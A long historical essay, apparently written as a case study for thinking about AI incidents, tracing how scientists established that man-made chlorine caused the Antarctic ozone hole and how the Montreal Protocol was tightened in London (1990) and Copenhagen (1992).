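This was probably enough to make chlorine the leading explanation, but not to settle the matter. All these instruments measured from the ground, and the team had to work out the height of the ClO from the shape of its radio signal. According to *Quantitative observations of the behavior of anomalous low altitude ClO*, the 1986 receiver covered too narrow a band of frequencies to do this well at low altitudes, so the researchers doubled its width for the following spring.

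The team also found little nitrous oxide over McMurdo. This was evidence against rising air, but it wasn't conclusive, because the air might have sunk earlier in the winter and then begun to rise. The hole had also become slightly shallower. October ozone near 80 degrees south averaged 212 Dobson units in 1986, up from 192 the year before, so the hole could still have been a natural fluctuation that was already passing.

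### Punta Arenas, 1987

Scientists had to fly into the hole to find out what was happening inside it. In early 1987 NASA's ER-2, a civilian version of the U-2 spy plane, was studying the tropical stratosphere from Darwin in Australia. Adrian Tuck, the project scientist for the Antarctic mission that followed, writes in *The Airborne Antarctic Ozone Experiment 30 years on* (2017) that scientists noticed the plane already carried much of what they needed. His colleagues added instruments to measure ClO and nitrous oxide, and by August the aircraft was in Punta Arenas, at the southern tip of Chile. About 160 scientists, engineers and technicians filled almost all of the town's 108 hotel rooms, according to a magazine report republished by NOAA.

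The mission cost about $15 million, and the Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American industry body, helped fund it. The ER-2 flew 12 times at up to about 19 kilometres, inside the layer where ozone was disappearing. A DC-8, a converted airliner, flew 13 times at up to 13 kilometres and measured the air above it. *The 1987 Airborne Antarctic Ozone Experiment* (Krueger, Ardanuy and colleagues, 1988) describes how NASA would not release either aircraft to Chile until satellite maps of ozone and weather charts could reach Punta Arenas reliably. The maps then arrived three to four hours after the satellite passed overhead and helped the planners find the edge of the hole.

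Before the first flight, on 17 August, the pilot bet that the forecast of −90 °C was wrong. He lost the bet and had to turn back at 67 degrees south because his fuel was about to freeze.

On a full flight the ER-2 went south at about 18 kilometres to 72 degrees, dropped quickly to 13, then turned north and climbed again. It therefore crossed the edge of the vortex twice, and each time the scientists could compare the air inside and outside. ClO was about 10 parts per trillion near 55 degrees south and 50 at 60 degrees, according to *In situ observations of ClO in the Antarctic*. It rose sharply further south, where Anderson, Brune and Proffitt (1989), in *Ozone destruction by chlorine radicals within the Antarctic vortex*, reported about 800 parts per trillion inside what they called the "chemically perturbed region" when their measurements began in late August.

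Ozone there was still largely intact on 23 August. It hardly changed as the aircraft flew into the region of high ClO, and Anderson and colleagues estimated that only about 15 per cent had been lost by then. Graphs in NOAA's *Scientific Observations Required to Understand the Antarctic Ozone Hole* show that on 16 September ozone fell as ClO rose across the edge of the vortex. Smaller changes in ClO were also matched by opposite changes in ozone. By October, ozone between 15 and 20 kilometres had fallen by more than 95 per cent from its August level.

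The campaign's best-known flight took place on 16 September, the same day delegates in Montreal adopted the treaty that halved CFC production. The campaign more likely influenced what governments did after the meeting than the meeting itself. Tuck recalls that the results had "an immediate impact" on the meeting, but this is hard to accept because the ER-2 was still flying six days after it ended.

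### Why the pattern ruled out the rivals

The August flights made the case that chlorine was destroying the ozone much more convincing than a single September flight could have. A September flight alone would have shown high ClO and low ozone on the same side of a boundary, and both could have been features of polar air, with neither causing the other. In August, ClO was high in the vortex before most of the ozone had gone, and the ozone then disappeared from the same air at a few per cent a day. At the aircraft's highest altitudes, that rate was consistent with the measured amount of ClO, if the Molinas' cycle worked as they thought.

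Measurements of the other gases did more to rule out the rival theories. In the core of the vortex, nitrous oxide and the two main CFCs stayed roughly constant through September while ozone fell sharply. If ozone-poor air had been rising from below, it would have brought more of these gases with it. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledged that the measurements might not represent the whole vortex, because the ER-2 sampled only one sector of the continent, near the Antarctic Peninsula. But they concluded that air movements were unlikely to have contributed much to the loss.

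The solar theory failed more clearly. It required extra nitrogen oxides, but the air inside the perturbed region contained only 0.5 to 4 parts per billion of reactive nitrogen, compared with 8 to 12 outside. The 1987 hole was also the deepest so far, with ozone near 80 degrees south averaging 157 Dobson units in October. This was eight years after the solar maximum that was supposed to have caused the hole.

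This left chlorine as the cause, but the treaty dealt with CFCs, and not all chlorine comes from them. In the hole, ClO alone reached about 1 part per billion, well above the natural level of 0.6 or less for all chlorine compounds together. Most of the excess came from industry, mainly as CFCs.

The remaining questions were mainly about how chlorine destroyed the ozone and what conditions it needed. ClO fell steeply below 18 kilometres, although ozone was disappearing there too. Bromine monoxide was much scarcer than some theories required, and the cycle involving it accounted for only 5 to 10 per cent of the destruction where the ER-2 flew. Weather also mattered, because the same chlorine would have destroyed little ozone without the cold and the closed vortex.

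### The Ozone Trends Panel

People do not live under the Antarctic vortex, so governments also needed to know whether ozone was thinning elsewhere. In 1985 scientists working with the Nimbus-7 satellite had reported a large worldwide decline, but ground stations showed a smaller one. To find out which was right, NASA set up the Ozone Trends Panel in October 1986 with two other American agencies and with the World Meteorological Organization and UNEP. More than 100 scientists took part, and the panel announced its conclusions in March 1988.

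Robert Watson, who had begun organising the Antarctic expeditions, chaired the panel. Its members included Rowland, as well as Mahlman, Fels and Schoeberl, who had all proposed that air movements caused the hole. Mahlman and Schoeberl also worked on the panel's Antarctic chapter, alongside Solomon. A finding that chlorine caused the hole is much harder to dismiss when proponents of the main rival theory have helped to write it.

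Besides reviewing published papers, the panel reanalysed nearly all the ground and satellite records of ozone. It found the main fault in a part that both ozone instruments on Nimbus-7 shared. The instruments compared the ultraviolet light that the atmosphere scattered back with the light arriving from the sun, which they measured using a plate that reflected sunlight into the detector. The plate darkened in orbit, making the sun seem dimmer. The atmosphere therefore appeared to scatter back a larger share of the sun's light, which looked like a loss of ozone. Earlier analysts had misjudged how fast the plate deteriorated.

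The satellite had no instrument that could measure the true rate, so the panel compared its readings with those of ground stations it passed over, and found that the satellite record had drifted by about 0.4 per cent a year. The panel put the global loss at a total of 2 to 3 per cent between October 1978 and October 1985, well below the reported rate of about 1 per cent a year. Some of that loss was natural, because solar activity declined over the same years and could account for 0.7 to 2 percentage points of it.

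Temperature provided a separate check on the satellite data, which had suggested that ozone at an altitude of 50 kilometres was falling by about 3 per cent a year. Such a loss would have cooled the upper stratosphere considerably, but temperatures there had fallen by only about 1.7 °C since 1979, consistent with a total ozone loss of less than 10 per cent. Fels did much of the work on this discrepancy but died before the publication of the World Meteorological Organization's *Report of the International Ozone Trends Panel 1988* (1988), which the panel dedicated to him.

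In January 1988, Bowman (1988) used the same satellite's data in *Global Trends in Total Ozone* to argue that the losses were global and about twice the estimated uncertainty. Two months later, the panel said that the archived data could not, on their own, give reliable global trends.

The ground stations had problems of their own, and the panel used outside data to find errors at individual stations. It then allowed for the solar cycle and for a natural reversal of tropical winds that repeats roughly every two years. Watson, Albritton and colleagues, in *Introduction*, gave the results for latitudes between 30 and 64 degrees north, a band that includes most of Europe and the United States. The losses are totals for the whole period from 1969 to 1986:

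| | Measured loss | Loss that most models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole year | 1.7 to 3.0% | – |
| Winter | 2.3 to 6.2% | 0.8 to 2.0% |
| Summer | – | 0.5 to 1.0% |

These losses were small compared with the hole, but they changed the argument because the negotiators in Montreal had lacked clear measurements of ozone loss over populated countries. The winter losses were also generally larger than models had predicted.

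The panel was more certain of some of these conclusions than others. It called the evidence that CFCs and halons were accumulating "undisputed". Its firmest finding about the cause of ozone loss was for Antarctica, where almost nobody lives. It wrote that "the weight of evidence strongly indicates" that man-made chlorine was primarily responsible for the loss there. It was also confident that ozone had thinned over the north, but said only that CFCs and other gases might be the cause, "wholly, or in part". It could not determine a trend from ground stations in the tropics or in the southern hemisphere outside Antarctica.

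Benedick later wrote that the "smoking gun" in the Antarctic was "proven in March 1988". The panel's own wording was a little weaker, and most of the proof came from flights six months earlier, but March 1988 is a reasonable date for when the cause became accepted. Later that month DuPont, the largest American producer of CFCs, said it would cooperate in phasing them out.

### Why it took less than three years

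Scientists accepted a cause 34 months after Farman's team published its discovery in May 1985. That was quick for a problem that involved poorly studied chemistry in a place that is dark for much of the year.

The scientists had a large head start. Molina and Rowland had proposed in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, so researchers knew which gases to look for and had spent a decade learning to measure them. Halley Bay had ozone records from before the damage began. The satellite had been in orbit since 1978, and the ER-2 needed only a few extra instruments. An international research partnership that began in 1984 already connected many of the agencies involved. It also helped that the theories made different predictions about things an aircraft could measure.

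Manufacturers also wanted an answer. According to Benedick, the British government stopped funding its scientists' work on Antarctic ozone in 1985, and the Chemical Manufacturers Association made up the difference. The association opposed controls, but it cared even more about resolving the uncertainty so that its members could plan. Companies do not usually fund research that could lead to strict rules against them, but these companies could still hope to learn that the weather had caused the hole.

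The researchers' greatest advantage was probably that the hole came back every year. When an accident happens only once, as an AI incident might, investigators have to rely on whatever records someone happened to keep. The ozone researchers could publish a theory one year, find out what their instruments had missed and return the next spring with better ones. But they had only one chance each spring. If the ER-2 had reached Chile a month later, it would have been too late to find high ClO and nearly intact ozone in the same air, and the scientists would have had to wait until August 1988 to try again.

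## London 1990: from halving CFCs to ending them

By the spring of 1988, governments had a treaty that would halve CFC production and strong evidence that man-made chlorine had opened the hole. With only a 50 per cent cut, the hole would return every spring for the foreseeable future. In June 1990 the parties met in London, replaced the cut with a complete phase-out and extended the controls to several chemicals that the 1987 treaty did not cover.

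### Why halving emissions was not enough

If a gas has a lifetime of τ years, the atmosphere removes a fraction 1/τ of it each year, so its concentration C changes at the rate

dC/dt = E − C/τ

Here E is the amount emitted each year, expressed as the rise in concentration it would cause if nothing were removed.

A simplified calculation for CFC-12, which does not come from any official assessment, illustrates what this means for a 50 per cent cut. According to UNEP's *Synthesis Report* (1989), CFC-12 supplied a quarter of the 3.0 parts per billion (ppb) of chlorine in the air in 1985. Each molecule contains two chlorine atoms, so there were about 375 parts per trillion of CFC-12. The calculation assumes that this grew by 18 parts per trillion a year, reaching about 450 by 1989, and uses a rounded lifetime of 100 years.

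The atmosphere would then remove 450/100 = 4.5 parts per trillion a year. For the concentration to grow by 18 despite that loss, emissions had to be 22.5. Halving them gives 11.25, still two and a half times the loss, so CFC-12 would keep accumulating until it levelled off at 1,125 parts per trillion. Just to hold it at 450, governments would have to cut emissions by 80 per cent, to 4.5.

The conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumed growth rate. Halving emissions stops the rise only if the concentration was growing no faster than the atmosphere was removing the gas, which is 1 per cent a year in this example. CFC production was rising by about 4 per cent a year in the late 1980s, so the concentration was almost certainly growing much faster than 1 per cent.

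The scientists who advised the parties made a similar calculation for all the main chlorine gases together. For each gas, they took the previous year's concentration, subtracted a year's decay and added the new emissions. They assumed that emissions would grow until 1990, stay level until the end of 2000 and then change at a stroke:

| Emissions after 2000 | Chlorine in 2100 | When chlorine falls below 2 ppb |
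|---|---|---|
| Same as in 1990 | about 10.5 ppb | never |
| 50% of 1985 level | above 5.3 ppb | never |
| 20% of 1985 level | 3.1 ppb | never |
| 10% of 1985 level | 2.4 ppb | after 2175 |
| None | below 2 ppb | 2073 |

An 80 per cent cut would have left chlorine in 2100 at roughly its 1989 level, much as the CFC-12 example suggests. Cutting emissions by 90 per cent instead of ending them would have delayed chlorine's return to 2 ppb by about a century.

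### Why the target was 2 parts per billion

The figure of 2 ppb came from the chlorine level at which the hole appeared. Large ozone losses over Antarctica began in the late 1970s, when the air contained about 1.5 to 2 ppb of chlorine. By 1989 it contained about 3 ppb. If the hole opened at around 2 ppb, keeping chlorine at 3 ppb would keep it open, and closing it would require chlorine to fall by at least a third.

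Robert Watson made this argument to the parties at their first meeting, in Helsinki in May 1989. Even if every country carried out the 1987 cuts, he said, chlorine would rise to more than 6 ppb over the next few decades, and the hole could never fill. UNEP's *Report Of The Parties To The Montreal Protocol* (1989) also records his warning that recovery would take decades to centuries even with a complete phase-out.

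Before the hole, governments had no obvious chlorine level to aim for. The models predicted that each increase in chlorine would lead to a few per cent less ozone decades later, and governments could argue indefinitely about how much loss to accept. Leaving the hole aside, the modelled difference between 1 and 2 ppb of chlorine was less than 2 per cent of the world's ozone. UNEP's advisers also expected no significant further ozone loss in the Arctic or worldwide if chlorine stopped rising. A government that cared only about its own latitude could therefore have accepted a stable level, so the case for reducing chlorine depended mainly on Antarctica.

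This threshold was rough. Scientists inferred it from when the hole appeared, because the models used in the assessment still could not reproduce the hole. They also assumed that the climate would stay the same and that bromine would not increase. The 3 ppb figure measured chlorine in gases near the ground, but some of the air over the winter pole had left the ground up to five years earlier, when it contained less chlorine. A target of 1.7 or 2.2 ppb would have been about as easy to defend.

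A chlorine target had a practical advantage over an ozone target because scientists could forecast chlorine from just the emissions and lifetime of each gas, without the ozone models that had failed to predict the hole. The lifetimes were uncertain by about 25 per cent, which could move the recovery date by years, but a 50 per cent cut would be insufficient anywhere in that range.

### What the 1989 assessment added

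Projections of this kind had started soon after Montreal. Hoffman and Gibbs (1988), at the US Environmental Protection Agency, published one titled *Future concentrations of stratospheric chlorine and bromine*. In October 1988, before the protocol took effect, officials meeting in The Hague set up four panels, on science, environmental effects, technology and economics, to review its limits. Watson co-chaired the science panel and Hoffman the economics panel. Several hundred experts from 30 countries contributed, and a working group of the parties combined the results in November 1989.

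In 1987 the scientific case for the treaty had been based on a prediction, but the working group could now point to ozone that man-made chlorine had already destroyed.

The group also compared five policies and estimated how much chlorine each would leave in the air. It assumed that every country would take part and that demand for the goods and services that used CFCs would grow by 3 per cent a year until 2050. It also assumed that HCFCs would replace some of the CFCs under every policy except the 1987 cuts. HCFCs are related gases that contain hydrogen, so most of what is released breaks down in the lower atmosphere, but the rest still carries some chlorine upwards.

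| Policy | Chlorine in 2050 | Antarctic ozone hole |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the 1987 cuts | about 8 ppb | as bad or worse |
| End CFCs only | about 6 ppb | as bad or worse |
| End CFCs, freeze methyl chloroform | about 4.5 ppb | similar |
| End CFCs, methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride | about 3.5 ppb | unchanged |
| The same, with far fewer HCFCs | slightly below the 1989 level | unchanged, recovering after 2100 |

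Even a complete end to CFCs would have allowed chlorine to double, because industry also used two solvents that the 1987 treaty had left out. Methyl chloroform was a cheap, general-purpose cleaner. Carbon tetrachloride was mainly a raw material for making CFCs, but some countries also used it for dry cleaning and in pesticides. Each supplied about 13 per cent of the chlorine in the air in 1985, so together they supplied more than natural sources, which accounted for 20 per cent.

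Methyl chloroform lasts only about six years in the atmosphere, and each molecule does far less damage than a CFC molecule. But industry released about 600,000 tonnes of it a year, compared with a million tonnes of all CFCs, and the forecasts assumed that its use would grow steadily. Phasing out CFCs completely instead of halving them would keep about 2 ppb of chlorine out of the atmosphere by 2050. Controlling the two solvents would have a larger effect, keeping out about another 2.5 ppb.

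The scenarios also suggest that the hole only partly determined how strict the treaty had to be. Even holding chlorine near its 1989 level required an end to CFCs and both solvents. The more ambitious aim of closing the hole involved much the same chemicals, but it added a reason to eliminate them quickly and completely and to limit their substitutes.

The advisers calculated how chlorine levels would depend on the date all emissions stopped. If emissions stopped in 1995, chlorine would peak at 4.24 ppb and fall below 2 ppb in 2055. Stopping in 2000 would mean a peak of 4.78 ppb and a return to 2 ppb in 2073, and stopping in 2005 would mean 5.28 ppb and 2091. Each year of delay therefore postponed recovery by between three and four years.

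Other estimates were higher. The main text of the same UNEP report says that a year of CFC emissions at the 1989 rate would delay recovery by about five years, and the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported a range of 5 to 10 years. The CFC-12 example helps explain why one year of emissions delays recovery by several years. A year's emissions are 22.5 parts per trillion, and only 4.5 parts per trillion are removed from the atmosphere each year, so removing them takes five years.

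The technology panel concluded that industry could cut CFCs by at least 95 per cent by 2000, end most uses of carbon tetrachloride and cut methyl chloroform by at least 90 per cent. The economics panel could not reliably estimate the cost of the damage from ozone loss but was confident that the benefits of the cuts far exceeded the costs.

### Governments promised a phase-out first

By the time the four panels reported, most of the governments involved had already promised to end CFCs, so the assessment cannot have prompted that promise. It had more influence on which chemicals the final agreement covered, and it gave governments evidence that they could meet the date they had chosen.

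The change became visible in March 1989, when the British government held the "Saving the Ozone Layer" conference in London. Ministers or officials came from 123 countries, many more than had joined the treaty. Nicholas Ridley, the environment secretary, chaired it and later told the parties that delegates had generally accepted the elimination of CFCs and halons as the ultimate goal.

The European Community's position had changed most. In 1987 it had been the main opponent of deep cuts. By the spring of 1989, in response to a British initiative, it was calling for CFCs to be eliminated by the end of the century, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1989), the official record of the British Parliament. After that, much of the remaining disagreement between the two sides was about dates.

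When the parties met in Helsinki that May, most delegations supported a cut of at least 85 per cent and several wanted a complete phase-out by 2000. News from the Arctic probably helped, and it alarmed northern governments more than anything that had happened over Halley Bay. Watson told the parties that an expedition had found about as much active chlorine in the Arctic as in the Antarctic spring. He thought the Arctic had so far escaped a hole mainly because its vortex usually breaks up before the sun returns in strength.

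On 2 May the governments present agreed, in the *Helsinki Declaration on the protection of the ozone layer* (UNEP, 1989), to end production and consumption of the CFCs in the treaty "as soon as possible but not later than the year 2000". They set no deadline for halons, which they would phase out "as soon as feasible", or for other important ozone-depleting substances, which they would "control and reduce". They also promised to look for ways to fund developing countries' switch to substitutes. The declaration was a political commitment, so the 50 per cent cut remained the legal limit until the parties changed it.

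In his Helsinki speech, Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, attributed the speed of the change to recent evidence that ozone was disappearing faster than scientists had thought, and to public alarm around the world (Tolba, 1989). He had opened the meeting by urging total elimination, so he had reason to present the outcome as a response to science and public opinion. Still, the timing fits his explanation, since the Ozone Trends Panel had reported 14 months earlier. Governments also now had a working agreement to tighten, because the treaty had taken effect in January 1989 and 36 countries and the European Community had ratified it by May.

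### What the parties agreed in London

The parties turned this promise into law at a meeting in London from 27 to 29 June 1990. Fifty-four parties attended, along with 42 countries that had not joined. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, told them that the existing targets were not ambitious enough. The schedule below applies to industrialised countries. The cuts are relative to 1986 levels for the chemicals covered in Montreal and 1989 levels for the new ones.

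| Chemical | Steps | Phase-out |
|---|---|---|
| The five CFCs covered in 1987 | 50% cut in 1995, 85% in 1997 | 2000 |
| The three halons covered in 1987 | freeze in 1992, 50% cut in 1995 | 2000, except essential uses |
| Ten other CFCs (new) | 20% cut in 1993, 85% in 1997 | 2000 |
| Carbon tetrachloride (new) | 85% cut in 1995 | 2000 |
| Methyl chloroform (new) | freeze in 1993, 30% cut in 1995, 70% in 2000 | 2005 |

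Producers could exceed these limits by 10 to 15 per cent of the base-year level to supply developing countries. The parties also listed 34 HCFCs as "transitional substances". Countries had to report how much of these they made and traded, but the treaty set no limit on them.

The European Community had wanted faster cuts in CFCs than those agreed in London. A minister set out its negotiating position in Hansard (1990) a few days before the meeting: a 50 per cent cut by 1991 or 1992, 85 per cent by 1995 or 1996, and a complete phase-out by 1997 if possible. The Community was more cautious about methyl chloroform, proposing only a 50 per cent cut by 2000, and London went further than that. The European Commission said it had accepted the CFC schedule reluctantly, and 13 countries signed a separate declaration promising to end CFCs by 1997.

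Environmental groups were also unhappy, mainly about the early years of the phase-out. David Doniger, a lawyer at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American group, told the Los Angeles Times that delegates seemed to care more about the symbolism of the end date than about keeping CFCs out of the air in the meantime. He had a good point, because when a gas lasts a century, the total amount released matters much more than the year production ends.

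The legal text supports him. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed in 1990 in London at the Second Meeting* (1990) replaced the old steps, including the 20 per cent cut due in mid-1993, with a new series that began in 1995. As a result, the legal limit on CFCs would be looser for eighteen months than the one agreed in Montreal.

From 1991 to the end of 1999, the London schedule allowed industrialised countries to make a total of about 5.5 times their 1986 output of CFCs. The Montreal schedule would have allowed about 7.25 times that output over the same period, and then half the 1986 output every year indefinitely. Most of the difference between the two agreements therefore came after 2000.

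One non-governmental group at the meeting similarly estimated that UNEP's proposal would allow another 5.5 million tonnes of CFCs and the Community's about 2 million. Another group complained that delegates were prepared to let chlorine pollution rise by 50 per cent before the phase-out was complete. That is close to what UNEP's advisers had calculated, since their peak of 4.78 ppb is nearly 60 per cent above 3 ppb.

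### Paying for developing countries to switch

The 60 parties in June 1990 accounted for more than 90 per cent of the world's production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals. But on UNEP's figures, a remainder of only 10 per cent would delay reaching 2 ppb from 2073 until after 2175.

The remainder was also likely to grow. Tolba told the meeting that two newly industrialising nations outside the treaty contained over a third of humanity. He must have meant India and China. The 1987 treaty let developing countries delay its controls for ten years if they kept their consumption within 0.3 kilograms per person a year. At that limit, a third of the world's population, then nearly 1.8 billion people, could have used about 530,000 tonnes a year, more than half of what the world produced in 1985. Both countries were far below the limit, but they wanted refrigerators, which used CFCs.

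The developing countries' objection was mostly about fairness. Industrialised countries had released nearly all the CFCs and now wanted to withdraw a cheap technology from everyone else. Their companies were also developing the replacements and would sell them. Several delegations asked for money without conditions attached. Some wanted the parties themselves to control any fund, and one thought the new technology should be free. Another delegate complained that rich governments could ban exports of harmful technology, yet said they could not guarantee exports of safe technology.

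The parties responded by creating the Multilateral Fund. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) gives its budget as $160 million for 1991 to 1993, with up to $80 million more as further countries joined. Industrialised countries would pay according to the scale the United Nations uses for its own budget, with no country paying more than a quarter of the total. The United States owed about $13.3 million a year, Japan $7.1 million and the Soviet Union $6.3 million.

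The fund pays "incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of doing without the controlled chemicals. For example, it can cover a refrigerator factory's costs of converting its production line, retraining its staff and paying royalties on a patented coolant, but not the cost of the factory itself. A committee of seven industrialised and seven developing countries supervises the spending. If it cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority within each group.

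Developing countries also gained some leverage in case the money did not arrive. The revised treaty says their capacity to comply "will depend upon" financial help and access to technology. If a country cannot meet its limits because that help has fallen short, it can notify the other parties. They must then consider what to do, and cannot start non-compliance proceedings against it in the meantime.

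The promise on technology was weaker than the promise on money. Each party had to take "every practicable step" to transfer the best substitutes on fair terms, but a government cannot easily order a private company to share a patent. One major potential contributor, unnamed in the official report, insisted that the fund must not become a precedent for other negotiations. The final text includes a clause stating that the fund is without prejudice to arrangements on other environmental issues.

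This was apparently enough for India and China. India's representative said the original protocol had discriminated against developing countries, but that the new text met many of their concerns and she would recommend it to her government. China's representative said he would recommend ratification. Neither statement bound a government, but both showed much more willingness to join than the Indian diplomat's remark before Montreal that the ozone layer was a rich man's problem.

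### Tightening the treaty without starting again

The parties made these changes through two legal instruments, an adjustment and an amendment. An adjustment tightens the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers and, as the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* explains, binds every party automatically under Article 2 of the protocol. An amendment adds new chemicals or duties and binds only the countries that ratify it.

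The new dates for the original five CFCs and three halons were an adjustment to the Protocol, so no parliament had to ratify them. They took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1991). Just over eight months after the meeting, international law bound every party to a complete phase-out.

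The other ten CFCs, the two solvents and the permanent version of the fund required an amendment, which needed 20 ratifications. The parties hoped to reach that number by the start of 1992 but did not, and the amendment took effect that August. Until a country ratified, it had no legal duty to control methyl chloroform, although the solvent was a large part of the chlorine problem. To avoid delaying the fund too, the parties set up an interim version that began work in 1991.

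Governments rarely agree in advance to be bound by stricter rules, but several things limited the risk in this case. An adjustment could apply only to chemicals a country had already agreed to control. The parties had to base it on the expert panels' assessments, and in London they adopted everything by consensus. Adjustments let governments change the limits without reopening the questions of trade, voting and membership that had taken so long to settle.

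The promise of another review also helped satisfy the parties that wanted faster cuts. In the London text, the parties committed to review the CFC schedule in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating" it, and to consider faster cuts in methyl chloroform the same year. As the meeting closed, the European Commission said it would use the review to push for ending CFCs as early as possible. So when the parties agreed to the London schedule, more than two years before its first new cut in CFCs, they were already planning to tighten it.

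## Copenhagen 1992: bringing the phase-out forward to 1996

The expert panels that prepared for the 1992 review found that ozone was thinning in summer as well as winter, and that industry could give up CFCs sooner than planned. In February 1992, NASA warned that an ozone hole might open within weeks over parts of North America and Europe. No hole like the Antarctic one appeared there that winter, but the parties still brought the end of CFC production forward from 2000 to 1996 when they met in Copenhagen in November.

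### Ozone loss outside winter

In 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel had found losses over the northern middle latitudes mainly in winter, when the sun is weak and people cover up. Losses in spring and summer would do more harm. Robert Watson and Daniel Albritton, who chaired the next science panel, announced in the World Meteorological Organization's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (1991) that there was now evidence of significant losses in those seasons too, in both hemispheres. The table gives the change in total ozone from 1979 to 1991, in per cent per decade, with 95 per cent confidence limits:

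| | December to March | May to August | September to November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite, 45°N | −5.6 ± 3.5 | −2.9 ± 2.1 | −1.7 ± 1.9 |
| Ground stations, 26–64°N | −4.7 ± 0.9 | −3.3 ± 1.2 | −1.2 ± 1.6 |
| Satellite, 45°S | −5.2 ± 1.5 | −6.2 ± 3.0 | −4.4 ± 3.2 |

The northern autumn figures are uncertain enough to be consistent with no change. *Ozone and Temperature Trends* (Stolarski, Bishop and colleagues) nevertheless described the losses as significant in all seasons. The longer ground record, which starts in 1970, supports that description better, showing an autumn loss of 1.2 ± 0.6 per cent per decade. The tropics showed no significant trend.

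The satellite figures were more reliable than in 1988, because scientists could now correct for the darkening plate without relying on ground stations, and the satellite and ground records still broadly agreed. The data ended in March 1991, three months before Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines, so the volcano could not have caused these losses.

The cause was less certain than over Antarctica. Models that included only reactions between gases could not reproduce the losses. But the stratosphere contains droplets of sulphuric acid at all latitudes, and chlorine can become active on them much as it does on polar clouds. When modellers added these reactions, the predicted loss at middle latitudes doubled or tripled, enough to explain most of the summer trend but only about half of the winter one. The panel concluded that chlorine and bromine were largely responsible, but conceded that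 there was "not a full accounting" of the losses.

Even if every country followed the London schedule, the panel expected chlorine to rise from about 3.4 parts per billion (ppb) to a peak of 4.1 around 2000. Ozone would then fall by about as much in the 1990s as it had in the 1980s. UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports of the Ozone Scientific Assessment Panel* (1991) put the total loss by 2000 at about 6 per cent in summer and 10 per cent in winter. It estimated that a sustained 10 per cent loss would cause 26 per cent more cases of non-melanoma skin cancer, which is common and rarely fatal.

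The scientists also calculated the effect of ending CFCs and carbon tetrachloride three years early and putting methyl chloroform on the same schedule. Chlorine would peak only about 0.2 ppb lower, but it would fall below 3 ppb in 2016 instead of 2027, and below 2 ppb in 2053 instead of 2060. A slightly lower peak brings these dates forward by years because chlorine declines so slowly. On the London schedule it would take 33 years to fall from 3 ppb to 2, or about 0.03 ppb a year, so a reduction of 0.2 ppb brings the date forward by roughly seven years. As a guide to cumulative ozone loss, the panel also combined how far and for how long chlorine would stay above 3 ppb into a single figure. The faster schedule would reduce that figure by nearly half.

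### Industry ahead of the treaty

In June 1991, before the new ozone findings came out, the parties asked their technical advisers whether production could end early, for example by 1997. About 240 experts from 38 countries worked on the answer. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that November that they had concluded industrialised countries could stop producing CFCs and halons "by 1997 or earlier", and methyl chloroform as early as 1995.

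The experts had good evidence that this was realistic. World consumption of CFCs was already 40 per cent below its 1986 level. UNEP calculated that, at that rate, industrialised countries would halve their use in 1992, three years before the treaty required it. Makers of spray cans and flexible foam had switched to hydrocarbons. Electronics firms were cleaning parts with water-based products or had changed their processes so that parts no longer needed cleaning. Refrigeration companies were recycling CFCs and using more ammonia and HCFCs, which are less damaging than CFCs. Halon use had fallen quickly in 1991, largely because people released less of it in training, tests and accidents.

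So by the end of 1991 governments had a new reason to phase out CFCs early and expert advice that this was possible. They were due to discuss it in Nairobi in April 1992 and decide in Copenhagen in November.

### The Arctic alarm

On 3 February 1992 NASA scientists announced at a press conference that they had found up to 1.5 ppb of chlorine monoxide (ClO) in the northern stratosphere, compared with about 1 ppb in the Antarctic hole in 1987. The main ozone-destroying cycle at the poles speeds up with the square of the ClO concentration, so at 1.5 ppb it would have run about twice as fast as in the Antarctic hole, given the same cold and sunlight.

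The scientists did not know whether the cold would last. If the Arctic vortex lasted until strong sunlight returned, there could be a large ozone loss over populated countries. According to Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, a campaign newsletter, NASA said that a hole might cover most of Canada, northern New England and northern Europe, with losses of up to 30 per cent over Toronto and Boston. The newsletter also reported that Environment Canada advised keeping everyone under 18 indoors all spring, then within a week advised "normal prudence" instead.

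The Senate responded quickly, voting 96 to 0 for an amendment demanding that President George H. W. Bush speed up the phase-out. Within three days of the press conference, officials were considering moving the deadline from 2000 to 1995, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. May Hasten Chemical Ban to Help Ozone*. On 11 February the White House announced that the United States would end production of CFCs, halons, methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride by 31 December 1995, with limited exceptions for essential uses and for servicing existing equipment. Bush also asked American companies to cut their output to half its 1986 level by the end of 1992, and urged other countries to speed up too.

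Fitzwater (1992), in *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on the Phaseout of Ozone-Depleting Substances*, justified the decision by "recent scientific findings" that ozone was disappearing faster than scientists had believed. He did not mention the Arctic, and the summer losses reported in 1991 would also fit that description. He added that American CFC production was already 42 per cent below its 1986 level, and that the Clean Air Act of 1990 let the administration bring the date forward without new legislation. The Arctic news almost certainly determined when Bush acted, but he might have abandoned the 2000 deadline without it, because the production cuts and existing legal authority made the decision unusually easy.

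Then the stratosphere warmed. By late February, ClO had dropped sharply, and scientists found no sign of a hole developing over the United States.

### A false alarm?

The journalist Ronald Bailey argued in Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992) that NASA had frightened the public without justification. One NASA scientist told him that NASA "really jumped the gun", and another called the announcement premature. Bailey suspected a financial motive, because the budget for NASA's climate programme was due to double. He quoted Melvyn Shapiro, a meteorologist at another federal agency, as saying, "This is about money." David Hofmann, an ozone scientist at Shapiro's agency, could not understand why NASA had not said that the eruption of Pinatubo might make 1992 a very unusual year.

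Hofmann's criticism is the most serious of these. Droplets from the Pinatubo eruption removed nitrogen compounds that would otherwise have made the chlorine inactive. Stolarski and colleagues cited early signs that Pinatubo had injected two to three times as much material as El Chichón had in 1982. The high ClO was therefore partly temporary, and people deciding how worried to be should have been told so. But CFCs were still part of the explanation, because the droplets made chlorine that was already there more destructive.

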